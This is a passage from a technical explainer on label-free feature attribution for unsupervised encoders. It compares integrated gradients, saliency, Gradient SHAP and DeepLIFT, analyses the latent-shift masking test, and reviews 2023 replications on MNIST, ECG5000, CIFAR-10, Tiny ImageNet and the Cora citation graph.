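The choice of baseline therefore affects which features can get non-zero scores. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that attribution quality depends on the baseline, and lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices for image classification. With a grey baseline, both the ink and the background of an MNIST digit could get non-zero scores. But a grey square is an odd input for an encoder trained only on white digits on black backgrounds.

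### Shapley values and Gradient SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to features, we start with the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much g_x changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in g_x when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders.

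When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which we switch them from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). If we switch x₁ first, the minimum stays at 0 until we switch x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit. If we switch x₂ first, x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each feature gets ½. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

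Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The Shapley values seem better here for predicting the effect of masking one feature at a time, because setting either feature to zero lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Someone relying on integrated gradients would wrongly expect masking x₂ to do nothing.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images. Three features have only 6 possible orders, but an MNIST image has 784 features and the number of orders is 784 × 783 × … × 1. Even a single order takes hundreds of runs of the encoder. Many of the inputs in these runs also combine parts of the image and the baseline in ways unlike anything in the encoder's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect this could distort the scores.

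SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a family of methods based on these values. Instead of always setting a missing feature to one fixed baseline, it averages the output over values the feature might have taken. Gradient SHAP tries to approximate the result using slopes. With the path corrected, Crabbé and van der Schaar's formula is

b_i(f, x) = (x_i − x̄_i) · E[∂g_x/∂x̃_i (x̄ + ε + U(x − x̄))].

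Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, ε is random noise, and E means the average over many draws. Captum can also draw the baseline at random from a set of examples. For each sample, its code does the following:

1. Add noise to the input and draw a baseline.
2. Pick a random point on the line between them and compute the slopes there.
3. Multiply each slope by the difference between the noisy input and the baseline.

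It then averages the results over the samples. A high score means much the same as with integrated gradients, except that the score can reflect many baselines instead of one.

The noise can affect the scores a lot. Crabbé and van der Schaar's formula uses noise with a standard deviation of 1, which on MNIST is as large as the whole range from black to white. Captum adds no noise unless the user asks for it. In the example encoder, noise at the formula's level would lower the score of x₁ from 4 to about 3.85, because it blurs the point where the first coordinate stops rising. The scores would then add up to about 5.85, so completeness would hold only approximately.

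According to the Captum documentation, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and that their effects add up. Independence means we can fill in a missing feature without looking at the others. Neither assumption fits images well, because a pixel in the middle of a white stroke probably has white neighbours, and an encoder recognises a stroke from combinations of pixels.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree when effects add up, as in the auxiliary function of the example encoder, where both give (4, 1, 1). They disagree when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (½, ½). Without noise, Gradient SHAP approaches the integrated gradients result as the number of samples grows.

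With a single baseline and no noise, Gradient SHAP is integrated gradients computed at random points instead of evenly spaced ones. If the two methods rank features the same way under these settings, that is only weak extra evidence that the ranking is right.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it does not need a series of points between them. It runs the encoder on both, records how much each unit's activation differs, and passes these differences back through the layers to the input features. It uses the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, instead of the slope that saliency would use.

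In the example, raising x₁ from 0 to 3 raises the first coordinate from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. This coordinate has a weight of 2 in g_x, so x₁ scores 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4. The full scores are again (4, 1, 1), computed with only one backward pass. DeepLIFT handles this kind of saturation because it uses the whole change, not just the slope at the end.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT uses ratios of larger changes instead of slopes. Unlike slopes, these ratios generally don't obey the chain rule, so the scores can depend on how a network breaks a calculation into layers. As with LRP, the proof that rotating the latent space leaves the scores unchanged does not automatically cover DeepLIFT.

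### From scores to a ranking

To rank the features, we have to decide how to treat negative scores. With integrated gradients, a negative score means that moving the feature from its baseline to its actual value lowered g_x. If three features score 4, −3 and 1, the feature with −3 ranks last by signed score but second by absolute score. The signed order is useful for finding which features push the representation towards f(x). The absolute order seems a better match for the masking test, which measures how far the representation moves in any direction.

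Captum's saliency function returns absolute slopes by default, while its Gradient SHAP function returns signed scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar's formula for saliency keeps the sign, and they describe masking the "most important" features without specifying whether a large negative score counts as important. If an experiment sorts the library's default outputs, it ranks features by absolute value for saliency and by signed value for Gradient SHAP. Part of any gap between the two methods could then come from the sorting.

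The choice between signed and absolute scores matters especially on MNIST. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so a signed ranking places all the black pixels ahead of any white or grey pixel with a negative score. After masking the positive pixels, the test would go through many steps that replace black with black and leave the image unchanged. An absolute ranking puts the black pixels last, where their order makes no difference.

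Each pixel in a colour photograph has separate red, green and blue values, so ranking pixels also requires a way to combine three scores. Captum returns a score for each colour. Xplique, another attribution library, follows the original saliency method from 2013 and gives each pixel the largest absolute slope among its colours. Adding signed scores instead could hide an important pixel, because opposite slopes for two colours would cancel out.

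The number of points also affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes this range as enough to get within 5% of the exact integral. In the example, the exact score for x₁ is 4. Using 10 points, one in the middle of each tenth of the line, gives 4.2, and using 50 points gives 3.96.

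Random points are less reliable. In the example, a single Gradient SHAP sample without noise gives x₁ a score of 6 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. Captum uses five samples by default, and their average is typically off by about 1.3. About once in 243 runs, all five points land on the flat part and x₁ comes last. This is rare because x₁ is far ahead of the other features. In an image, hundreds of pixels may have similar scores, so using few samples could change their order considerably.

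Completeness provides a partial check. A user can add up the scores and compare the total with g_x(x) − g_x(x̄). A large gap means the method needs more points, though a small one doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking.

When Langezaal and colleagues repeated the original experiments, integrated gradients ran faster than Gradient SHAP. They report that Crabbé and van der Schaar had chosen Gradient SHAP for one experiment because it was more efficient. With five samples, Gradient SHAP should need far fewer slopes and therefore less computing time, so the result probably reflects the settings or the overhead of this particular code.

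## The masking test and the distance a representation moves

For the made-up encoder with three features, integrated gradients ranks x₁ first and saliency ranks it last. Both rankings follow correctly from their formulas, so rechecking the arithmetic won't show which to trust. Crabbé and van der Schaar test rankings by experiment, in what they call a consistency check. They erase the features that a method ranks highest, run the encoder again and measure how far the representation has moved. If the ranking is good, the representation should move further than when they erase features at random.

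For one encoder and one attribution method, the test has these steps:

1. Compute the attribution score of every feature of a test input x and sort the features by score.
2. Choose a number M and build a mask m with one entry per feature: 0 for the top M features and 1 for all the others.
3. Build the masked input x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̄, where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Features with a 1 keep their own value, and features with a 0 take the value of the baseline x̄.
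4. Run the encoder on x̃ and compute the latent shift ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖, the straight-line distance between the two representations.
5. Do this for every test input and average the shifts.
6. Repeat for several values of M and plot the average shift against M.
7. Draw a second curve in the same way, but with M features chosen at random. This is the random control.

The test keeps the encoder fixed and computes the scores only once, from the original input, so it needs little compute. When Langezaal and colleagues repeated it on digits, heartbeats and colour photographs, all three together took about 46 minutes on one graphics processor.

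The example encoder, f(x) = (min(x₁, 2), x₂, 2x₃), maps the input (3, 1, 0.5) to the representation (2, 1, 1). Masking replaces a feature with its baseline value of zero. Masking x₁ changes the representation to (0, 1, 1), a shift of 2, while masking x₂ or x₃ gives a shift of 1. Integrated gradients gives scores of (4, 1, 1), so x₁ is masked first and the shift is 2. Saliency gives scores of (0, 1, 2), so x₃ is masked first and the shift is 1. Masking one feature at random gives an average shift of (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33.

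With two features masked, integrated gradients removes x₁ and one of the two tied features, which shifts the representation by √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. Saliency removes x₃ and x₂, which shifts it by √2 = 1.41. The average shift over all three possible pairs is 1.96.

| Features masked | Integrated gradients | Saliency | Random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.96 |
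| 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

Integrated gradients passes the test. Saliency does worse than chance because it ranks the most influential feature last. The last row is the same for every ranking, since masking every feature turns any input into the baseline.

A single random draw would be a poor control here because it picks x₁ a third of the time and then ties with integrated gradients. Averaging over many test inputs removes most of this luck, and Crabbé and van der Schaar also draw a 95% confidence interval around each curve. If the interval reflects differences between test images, it will be very narrow on MNIST. With 10,000 test images, it extends only about 2% of the standard deviation on either side, so even a small gap between two curves will look clear.

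Such an interval does not show how the result would change with a newly trained encoder. In their replication, Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023) report shifts over five runs for several kinds of disentangled VAE trained on MNIST. For one of them, masking the top 10% of pixels gave an average shift of 2.84, with a standard deviation of 1.45 between runs. Masking every pixel gave 28.35, with a standard deviation of 1.03. The ranking of pixels cannot affect the shift when every pixel is masked, so the encoders must have differed from run to run.

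### From pixel-flipping to latent shift

Crabbé and van der Schaar describe their test as analogous to pixel-flipping, a test developed for classifiers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, worked with digit images whose pixels had only two states. They flipped pixels in order of score and tracked the classifier's prediction.

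Pixels in colour photographs have no opposite state to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times with new random values. They reasoned that a region matters if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the classifier's score. Crabbé and van der Schaar use one fixed baseline per input, so their result depends more on the choice of replacement values.

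Samek and colleagues summarise a curve by the area over it (AOPC), which is the average drop in the class score over all steps, including step zero:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

f is the score of the predicted class, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the result is averaged over all images. The same summary works for latent shifts. In the example, it gives 1.67 for integrated gradients, 1.44 for the random control and 1.22 for saliency.

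They also included a random order for comparison. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, maps based on gradients did worse than random. On photographs from MIT Places, the dataset the same classifier had been trained on, those maps at first did clearly better than random. Samek and colleagues attributed the poor result on SUN397 to gradients being unreliable for images unlike the training data. The same problem could affect the abnormal recordings used to test the heartbeat encoder.

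The term "pixel-flipping" now also covers tests that only erase parts of an image. For example, *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* uses it for a test that sets pixels or larger segments to zero in 70 chest X-rays.

When the test moves to encoders, the main change is that it measures a distance, which has no direction, instead of a class score, which can go up or down. Bach and colleagues used the direction of the class score to test negative pixel scores. They took images of a 3, computed the map for the class 8, and flipped the pixels that counted most against an 8. Partway through, the classifier identified some of these images as an 8. A latent shift shows only that the masked pixels mattered, not whether the digit's representation is now closer to that of an 8 or unlike that of any digit.

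### Which features to mask first

Samek and colleagues call their order "most relevant first". One can also mask the *least* relevant features first, and a good ranking should then keep the shift small for as long as possible. In the example, the shifts in this reversed order are 1, 1.41 and 2.45 for integrated gradients and 2, 2.24 and 2.45 for saliency. The features that saliency ranks low therefore move the representation more than the ones it ranks high. Comparing the two orders needs no random control, unlike the standard test, and a catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the comparison among its sanity checks.

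Masking the most relevant features first is also called deletion. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores features one by one, beginning with the highest-ranked. For an encoder, the distance to f(x) should then fall quickly. In the example, the distance starts at 2.45. Restoring x₁ first lowers it to 1.41, but restoring x₃ first, which saliency ranks highest, lowers it only to 2.24.

Both figures already appeared in the least-relevant-first results because restoring the top M of d features produces the same input as masking the bottom d − M. As long as both tests use the same baseline, an insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve read from right to left, so running both tests adds no information.

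Deletion and insertion can disagree when features interact. Suppose an encoder outputs max(x₁, x₂), with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Deleting x₁ changes nothing because x₂ is still 1, but inserting x₁ alone restores the full output. If the encoder outputs min(x₁, x₂) instead, deleting either feature reduces the output to zero, and inserting only one leaves it there. Deletion is therefore good at finding features the encoder needs, while insertion is good at finding features that are sufficient by themselves. Crabbé and van der Schaar use only deletion, so their test may undervalue a ranking that starts with one of several interchangeable pixels.

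### Reading the curve

Crabbé and van der Schaar expect the representation to shift more when the masked features are more important. Pariza and colleagues break this pattern into three claims that can fail independently: the curve rises sharply at first, flattens later, and stays above the random control.

A steep start suggests both that the ranking has found influential features and that the encoder depends heavily on a few of them. A slow start is harder to interpret. In all 24 of the replication's disentangled VAE configurations, the shift grew more between 5% and 10% of pixels than over the first 5%, and faster still between 10% and 20%. In one configuration, it was 0.86 at 5%, 5.12 at 10% and 24.97 at 20%. The ranking could be at fault, or a stroke may simply remain recognisable with a few pixels missing.

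The flattening is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that masking each of 100 features moves the representation by 1, in a direction at right angles to all the others. Masking M of them then moves it by √M. The first ten features move it by 3.16, almost a third of the final distance of 10, although all 100 matter equally. Any ranking of these features, including a random one, would give the same flattening curve.

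A second cause on MNIST is that most of each image is already black. In all 24 VAE configurations, masking 50% of pixels produced the same average shift as masking 80% or 100%. Presumably the mask had covered all the ink by 50% and then only replaced black with black. If the scores came from integrated gradients or Gradient SHAP, this also suggests that the code sorted them by absolute value, since a signed order would have masked any ink with negative scores last.

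A flat curve can also come from something odd in the set-up. Pariza and colleagues tried a softer mask on MNIST that used (1 − xᵢ)/max(x) instead of 0 for the important pixels, and the shift stopped growing after 10% of pixels. They blame gradient saturation, but changing only the mask doesn't change the scores. With a black baseline, their formula still turns a white pixel black and moves a mid-grey pixel halfway to black. The curve should therefore hardly have changed, and it is unclear why it did.

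The gap between the ranking's curve and the random control's is the most informative part of the plot, because both curves come from the same encoder and end at the same point, but its size depends on the data as well as the ranking. Samek and colleagues found much smaller gaps on scene photographs than on ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object, and they argue that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. If an encoder uses all its features equally, even a perfect ranking can't beat a random one. The gap can also grow because the control is weak or the masked images are unnatural.

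### Comparing encoders of different scale

Raw shifts from different encoders are not comparable. Multiplying the whole representation by ten makes every latent shift ten times larger, but the ranking and its quality stay the same.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Across the 24 VAE configurations, the average shift from masking the whole image ranged from 4.92 to 40.81. Much of this variation probably comes from the training penalty that pulls representations towards a standard bell curve. For one type of VAE without the extra smoothness penalty, the average shift was 40.81 at a pull strength of 1, 8.92 at 5 and 7.35 at 10.

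One fix is to divide each shift by the final shift, ‖f(x) − f(x̄)‖. The table shows the results for the encoders with the largest and smallest final shifts.

| Pixels masked | Largest: raw shift | Share of final | Smallest: raw shift | Share of final |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.86 | 2% | 0.63 | 13% |
| 10% | 5.12 | 13% | 1.56 | 32% |
| 20% | 24.97 | 61% | 3.72 | 76% |
| 100% | 40.81 | 100% | 4.92 | 100% |

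The first encoder seems to react far more strongly to its top pixels in raw units, but the second reacts more strongly at every step when each shift is measured as a share of the final shift. Each share here is one published average divided by another, and dividing for each image before averaging would be better. Dividing also can't undo a change that stretches only one axis of the representation space. Two attribution methods on the *same* encoder share a scale, so their curves can be compared without this correction.

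Another variant in the DFKI catalogue divides the effect by how much the input changed, because some masks alter an input more than others. This can reverse the result. In the example, masking x₁ changes the input by 3 and the representation by 2, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio is 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₃. Saliency's order now scores best, because the ratio measures sensitivity per unit of input change, which is close to what saliency measures. The standard test instead measures the total effect of replacing a feature.

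### The scores and the shift measure different things

The attribution methods explain g_x, an inner product, but the test measures a distance. Crabbé and van der Schaar don't discuss the difference, but it follows from expanding the square of the distance:

‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x̃)‖² − 2g_x(x̃).

The first term is the same for every mask, so the shift grows when g_x falls, or when the masked input's representation, f(x̃), gets longer while g_x stays the same. The scores account for g_x but not for the length of f(x̃).

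In the example, masking x₁ gives 6 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 4, whose square root is the shift of 2 found earlier. Masking x₂ gives 6 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 1. Integrated gradients ranks the features correctly here, but it may not for other encoders. For example, another encoder could produce the same representation, (2, 1, 1), but double it to (4, 2, 2) when one feature is masked. This raises g_x from 6 to 12, so the feature would tend to get a negative score and end up at the bottom of a signed ranking, even though the representation moves by 2.45, as far as it would if masking reduced it to zero.

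Since g_x only registers movement along the direction of f(x), a fall in g_x puts a lower limit on the shift:

‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ ≥ (g_x(x) − g_x(x̃)) / ‖f(x)‖.

Masking x₁ lowers g_x by 4, so the representation must shift by at least 4/2.45 = 1.63, and it actually shifts by 2. Masking x₂ lowers g_x by only 1, which guarantees a shift of at least 0.41, but the actual shift is 1. A big fall in g_x therefore always means a big shift, but the shift can also be big when the fall is small, because the representation can move mostly at right angles to the original representation.

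The standard test is therefore better at confirming that the top-ranked features matter than at finding features that were ranked too low. A method can beat the random control by a wide margin if its top-ranked features lower g_x, even if features near the bottom would have moved the representation further. Masking the lowest-ranked features first would be more likely to reveal them.

The mismatch disappears if the encoder scales every representation to length one. The identity then becomes

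‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² = 2 − 2g_x(x̃),

so whichever mask lowers g_x the most also gives the largest shift. The integrated gradients scores add up to half the squared shift from masking the whole input. Saliency gets no benefit from this, because all its scores are zero for such an encoder.

### Moving the origin of the latent space

Distances don't depend on where the origin of the latent space lies, but inner products do. If we add a constant vector c to every representation, it cancels in the shift:

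‖(f(x) + c) − (f(x̃) + c)‖ = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖.

The auxiliary function becomes ⟨f(x) + c, f(x̃) + c⟩, which weights the coordinates by f(x) + c instead of f(x). The proof that rotations leave the scores unchanged does not cover this function.

Adding c = (−2, 0, 0) to the example encoder changes the representation of the input from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The first coordinate now has a weight of zero, so the auxiliary function is x̃₂ + 2x̃₃. Integrated gradients scores the features (0, 1, 1), and x₁ falls from first place to last. Masking x₁ still moves the representation by 2, more than masking either of the other features.

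| Features masked | Integrated gradients, original origin | Integrated gradients, moved origin | Random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.96 |

Whether the method passes the test depends on the origin, even though the encoder is essentially the same. Real training can leave the origin almost as arbitrary as it is in this example. The MNIST encoder ends with a linear layer and its decoder starts with one, so the encoder can add any constant to its output and the decoder can subtract it without changing the reconstruction. Zero has a more definite meaning in other encoders. An average of ReLU outputs is zero only when all the outputs are zero, and the penalty on a VAE pulls its representations towards zero.

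A possible remedy is to measure representations relative to the baseline's, by explaining ⟨f(x) − f(x̄), f(x̃) − f(x̄)⟩ instead of g_x. Any constant added to the representation then cancels. For the example encoder, integrated gradients gives (4, 1, 1) wherever the origin lies, and in general its scores add up to ‖f(x) − f(x̄)‖², the square of the distance at which every masking curve ends. Saliency would still rank x₁ last, since moving the origin does not remove saturation. The ranking would also depend more on the baseline, which would now set the weights of the coordinates as well as the values that replace the masked features.

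## Results of the masking test on images, heartbeats and graphs

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the masking test on three encoders, using the auxiliary function without moving the origin. Every attribution method beat the random control on every encoder, and integrated gradients came first each time. Replications published in 2023 confirmed these results for digits and heartbeats and only partly confirmed them for colour photographs. The results did not hold on a citation graph.

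### The original experiments

Masking an MNIST image replaces pixels with the black baseline, which erases parts of the digit. During training, Crabbé and van der Schaar added noise with a variance of 1/3 to each pixel, a standard deviation of about 0.58 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The network learned to redraw digits from images so noisy that individual pixels were far too dark or too bright. Blackening a few scattered pixels does milder damage of the same kind, so the random control's masks should have little effect on this encoder at first. A ranking whose top pixels sit side by side can erase a whole piece of a stroke, which independent noise almost never does. Part of the gap between the two curves may therefore come from the pretext task rather than the quality of the ranking.

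The 5,000 heartbeats in the ECG5000 dataset come from one 20-hour recording, so the heartbeat result concerns a single patient. Training on the normal heartbeats left 2,081 abnormal ones for the test.

In the heartbeat test, masking a time step replaces that part of an abnormal heartbeat with the average value from normal heartbeats, and masking all 140 steps turns every test input into the same typical normal heartbeat. A time step can therefore count as important only if it distinguishes the abnormal heartbeat from a normal one. Full masking also brings the input closer to the encoder's training data, whereas blackening a digit moves it further away.

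The CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the Gaussian blur used for the baseline, with a kernel of 21 pixels and a width of 5, is very strong. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels almost vanish, but shading that changes gradually across the whole picture keeps more than half its contrast. A fully masked ship on a blue sea would still be a pale patch on blue. The test can therefore show that the encoder depends on edges and texture, but it reveals much less about the overall layout of colours, most of which survives the blur.

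Crabbé and van der Schaar count each photograph as 3 × 32² = 3,072 features, one for every colour value. The mask, as they define it, can blur a pixel's red value without changing its green and blue values, which gives the pixel a colour found in neither the original nor the baseline.

On all three encoders, the latent shift rose sharply over the first few top-ranked features, then more slowly, and stayed well above the random control. The results appear as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to say how large the lead of integrated gradients was. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the scores identify the features "most relevant" to the encoder, but beating the random control shows only that the top-ranked features matter more than average.

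They also ran a second experiment on MNIST, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the top-ranked pixels, trained a new autoencoder on the remaining pixels, and measured its loss on test images. The loss rose more than when they removed random pixels. Since the new autoencoder was trained on images with missing pixels, unfamiliar inputs cannot easily explain the difference. But they measured the loss of a new network, not the one the scores explain, and that loss depends on the decoder as well as the encoder.

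### Four replications

The 2022 ML Reproducibility Challenge invited teams to reproduce the central claims of recent machine learning papers. In July 2023, *ReScience C*, a journal for replications, published four papers from the challenge on label-free explainability. Two are the studies by Langezaal and colleagues and by Pariza and colleagues. The others are Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues' *Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”* (2023) and Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues' *[Re] Reproducibility Study* (2023).

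Papp and colleagues tested the claim, among others, that masking the highest-scoring features moves the representation further than masking random pixels. In their abstract, they describe the results as reproducible, without singling out any dataset, and report extending the code to run on more datasets.

Langezaal et al. and Pariza et al. both report the test results separately for each dataset, so readers can compare them with the original ones. Both plot saliency, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, but not DeepLIFT.

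| Dataset | Encoder and length of representation | Baseline | Study | Best method | Random control beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Denoising autoencoder, 4 | Black image | Crabbé and van der Schaar; Langezaal and colleagues; Pariza and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Yes, in all three |
| ECG5000 | LSTM autoencoder, 64 | Average normal heartbeat | The same three | Integrated gradients | Yes, in all three |
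| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR with ResNet-18, 512 | Blurred copy of the image | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Integrated gradients | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Same design, trained again | Blurred copy of the image | Langezaal and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Yes for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP; unclear for saliency |
| CIFAR-10 | Same design, trained again | Blurred copy of the image | Pariza and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Not reliably |
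| Tiny ImageNet | Denoising autoencoder, 16 | Not stated | Pariza and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Yes |
| Cora | Variational graph autoencoder, 16 | Graph without links | Pariza and colleagues | Not integrated gradients | Not reliably |

The agreement on MNIST and ECG5000 is good evidence that those results hold when the models are retrained, but weaker evidence that they would hold in a new implementation, because both teams started from Crabbé and van der Schaar's code. Langezaal and colleagues fixed a broken import and two function arguments that were in the wrong order, and Pariza and colleagues made similar small fixes. Any unusual choice in the original code, such as sorting the scores by signed instead of absolute value, would have carried over into both replications.

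The encoders are also small compared with the largest image encoders now in use, which have more than a billion parameters. According to Pariza and colleagues, the MNIST model has about 87,000 parameters, the heartbeat model 249,000 and the SimCLR model 12.5 million.

Langezaal and colleagues add a fourth kind of encoder, the stacked capsule autoencoder, which breaks an image into parts and records the position of each. They write that this strengthens the claims about attribution because the method also works on a new autoencoder. They compare its maps and top training examples with those of other encoders but report no masking curve for it. Their results show that the software can produce scores for this encoder, but not whether those scores rank pixels better than chance.

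### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Langezaal and colleagues got curves shaped differently from the original ones. In the results section, they name only integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP as still beating the random control. In the discussion, however, they write that all three methods, including saliency, beat it significantly, and later that only integrated gradients "truly matched" the original result. The statement in the results section seems the safest to rely on because it is the most specific about the random control.

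Pariza and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over random masking on CIFAR-10. They list no other problem with that dataset, which implies that integrated gradients still ranked first, but the ranking means little if the best method is no better than random masking.

These two reports may conflict less than they seem to. Pariza and colleagues tested the claim that all the attribution methods produce a larger shift than random masking. One failing method is enough to refute that claim, and they don't specify how many failed. If only saliency fell below the random control, Pariza and colleagues would be right to call the claim not reproducible, and Langezaal and colleagues would also be right that the other two methods beat random masking.

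Saliency would be the most likely of the three methods to fail with a blurred baseline. Suppose a photograph has a colour value of 0.70 in a clear sky, which blurs to 0.69, and another of 0.90 on the edge of a wing, which blurs to 0.50. If the slope of g_x is 3 for the sky and 1 for the wing everywhere between the original and blurred values, saliency ranks the sky first, but masking it lowers g_x by only 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Masking the wing lowers g_x by 0.40, and masking one of the two at random lowers it by 0.215 on average. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, so it ranks the wing first. This would explain a failure by saliency, but not by the other two methods.

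When both teams asked about the discrepancy, Crabbé and van der Schaar answered that the SimCLR networks probably had different weights. In their appendix, Langezaal and colleagues say the most likely cause is that the networks had different starting values before training.

Neither team reports testing this explanation, and Pariza and colleagues say they lacked the time and computing power to pursue it. A simple test would be to train SimCLR from several sets of starting weights and draw a masking curve for each. Another would be to run the replication's code on the original trained network. If this reproduced the original curve, the cause would lie in the encoder; otherwise it would have to be in the code, the software libraries or the settings.

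Retraining can change a masking curve, as it did for the variational autoencoders that Pariza and colleagues trained on MNIST. With 5% of pixels masked, the standard deviation over five runs was about 60% of the average shift for one configuration and under 10% for another. But the tables contain no random control, so we can't tell from them whether retraining ever changes which curve is highest.

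A separate experiment by Langezaal and colleagues suggests that the two studies may have differed in more than their starting weights. For each test image, they found the training images most important to its representation and counted how often these belonged to the same class as the test image. On CIFAR-10, the rates were higher than in the original study "in a very consistent manner", so the new encoder seems to group photographs by class better than the original did. Langezaal and colleagues attribute this difference to the starting weights too, again without a test. Unlucky starting weights could produce a worse encoder, but a difference in the length or settings of training seems at least as plausible.

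The published computing times are also consistent with differences in training. Pariza and colleagues list nine GPU-hours for repeating the masking tests on all three datasets, while Langezaal and colleagues needed less than one on the same type of graphics card. Some of the extra time may have gone into trying to find out what was wrong with CIFAR-10.

Even if the starting weights turn out to be the cause, that would not restore the original claim, because one SimCLR network would have passed the test while another, equally valid one failed. Crabbé and van der Schaar's finding that all methods beat the random control would then apply only to the network they trained, and anyone using a different SimCLR encoder would have to run the test again before trusting its maps.

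### Larger photographs and other baselines

Pariza and colleagues also tried Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs in 200 classes. They used the design of the MNIST denoising autoencoder, but enlarged it to fit the photographs and gave it a representation of 16 numbers. All the original findings held. The shift rose steeply and then levelled off, the attribution methods beat the random control, and integrated gradients performed best.

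The result makes it unlikely that label-free attribution fails on colour photographs in general. It does not explain what went wrong on CIFAR-10, because the two tests differ in several ways. SimCLR is trained to tell photographs apart, while the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct them. The autoencoder also compresses its input much more, keeping one number for every 768 colour values, compared with one for every six in the CIFAR-10 encoder. Its representation therefore probably records mostly broad patches of brightness and colour. The baselines may differ too. If the autoencoder test used a black baseline, as the MNIST experiment did, masking would directly change the brightness that such an encoder records.

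Two more runs could separate these causes, one testing the CIFAR-10 encoder with a black baseline and the other testing the Tiny ImageNet encoder with a blurred baseline. If the problem appeared only with the blurred baseline, SimCLR would not be the cause.

Pariza and colleagues changed the baseline on MNIST in two experiments that also used their softer mask. In the first, the baseline for a pixel with value x was 1 − x, making the baseline the negative of the image. (They divide by the brightest value in the image, which is normally 1.) In the second, they multiplied this negative by random noise. None of the original trends held in either experiment. They concluded from this that masks and baselines should not depend on the input.

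The formulas show that the first experiment hardly tested a negative baseline. A masked pixel is a mixture, m·x + (1 − m)·x̄, where m is its entry in the mask. Pariza and colleagues set both m and x̄ to 1 − x for the important pixels, which gives

(1 − x)·x + x·(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x).

A white pixel becomes black, and a black pixel stays black even though its baseline is white. A mid-grey pixel doesn't change. In the second experiment, noise replaces part of the mixture, but the results for pure black and pure white pixels are the same. Since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, the masked images should look much like those in the original test.

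The ranking may have changed, though. If integrated gradients also used the negative as its baseline, black background pixels would differ from their baseline and could get high scores. Masking them would still have no effect, so the shift would start more slowly. This could explain some of the failure, but not why the curve in the first experiment went flat after 10% of pixels.

The broader conclusion about baselines also conflicts with the original study. Integrated gradients passed the test on CIFAR-10 with a blurred baseline, which depends entirely on the input, in both Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiment and the replication by Langezaal and colleagues. A proper test of a negative baseline would keep the ordinary mask of zeros and ones, so that masked background pixels turned white.

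### A citation graph

The last dataset that Pariza and colleagues added, Cora, is a network of 2,708 academic papers joined by 5,429 citation links. A list of 1,433 numbers describes each paper. A variational graph autoencoder combines these numbers with information from linked papers to represent each paper with 16 numbers. The autoencoder's pretext task is to predict which papers are linked.

Here the features are papers instead of pixels. To mask a paper, Pariza and colleagues cut all its links, and the baseline is the same set of papers with no links. Each paper keeps its 1,433 numbers, so the test measures only what the encoder gets from the links. The shift still rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but the attribution methods did not reliably beat the random control, and integrated gradients was not the best of them.

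Pariza and colleagues argue that this result occurs because gradients saturate on discrete values, and they cite earlier work on explaining graph networks in support. The encoder reads a table of links, called the adjacency matrix, which contains only ones and zeros because a link is either present or absent.

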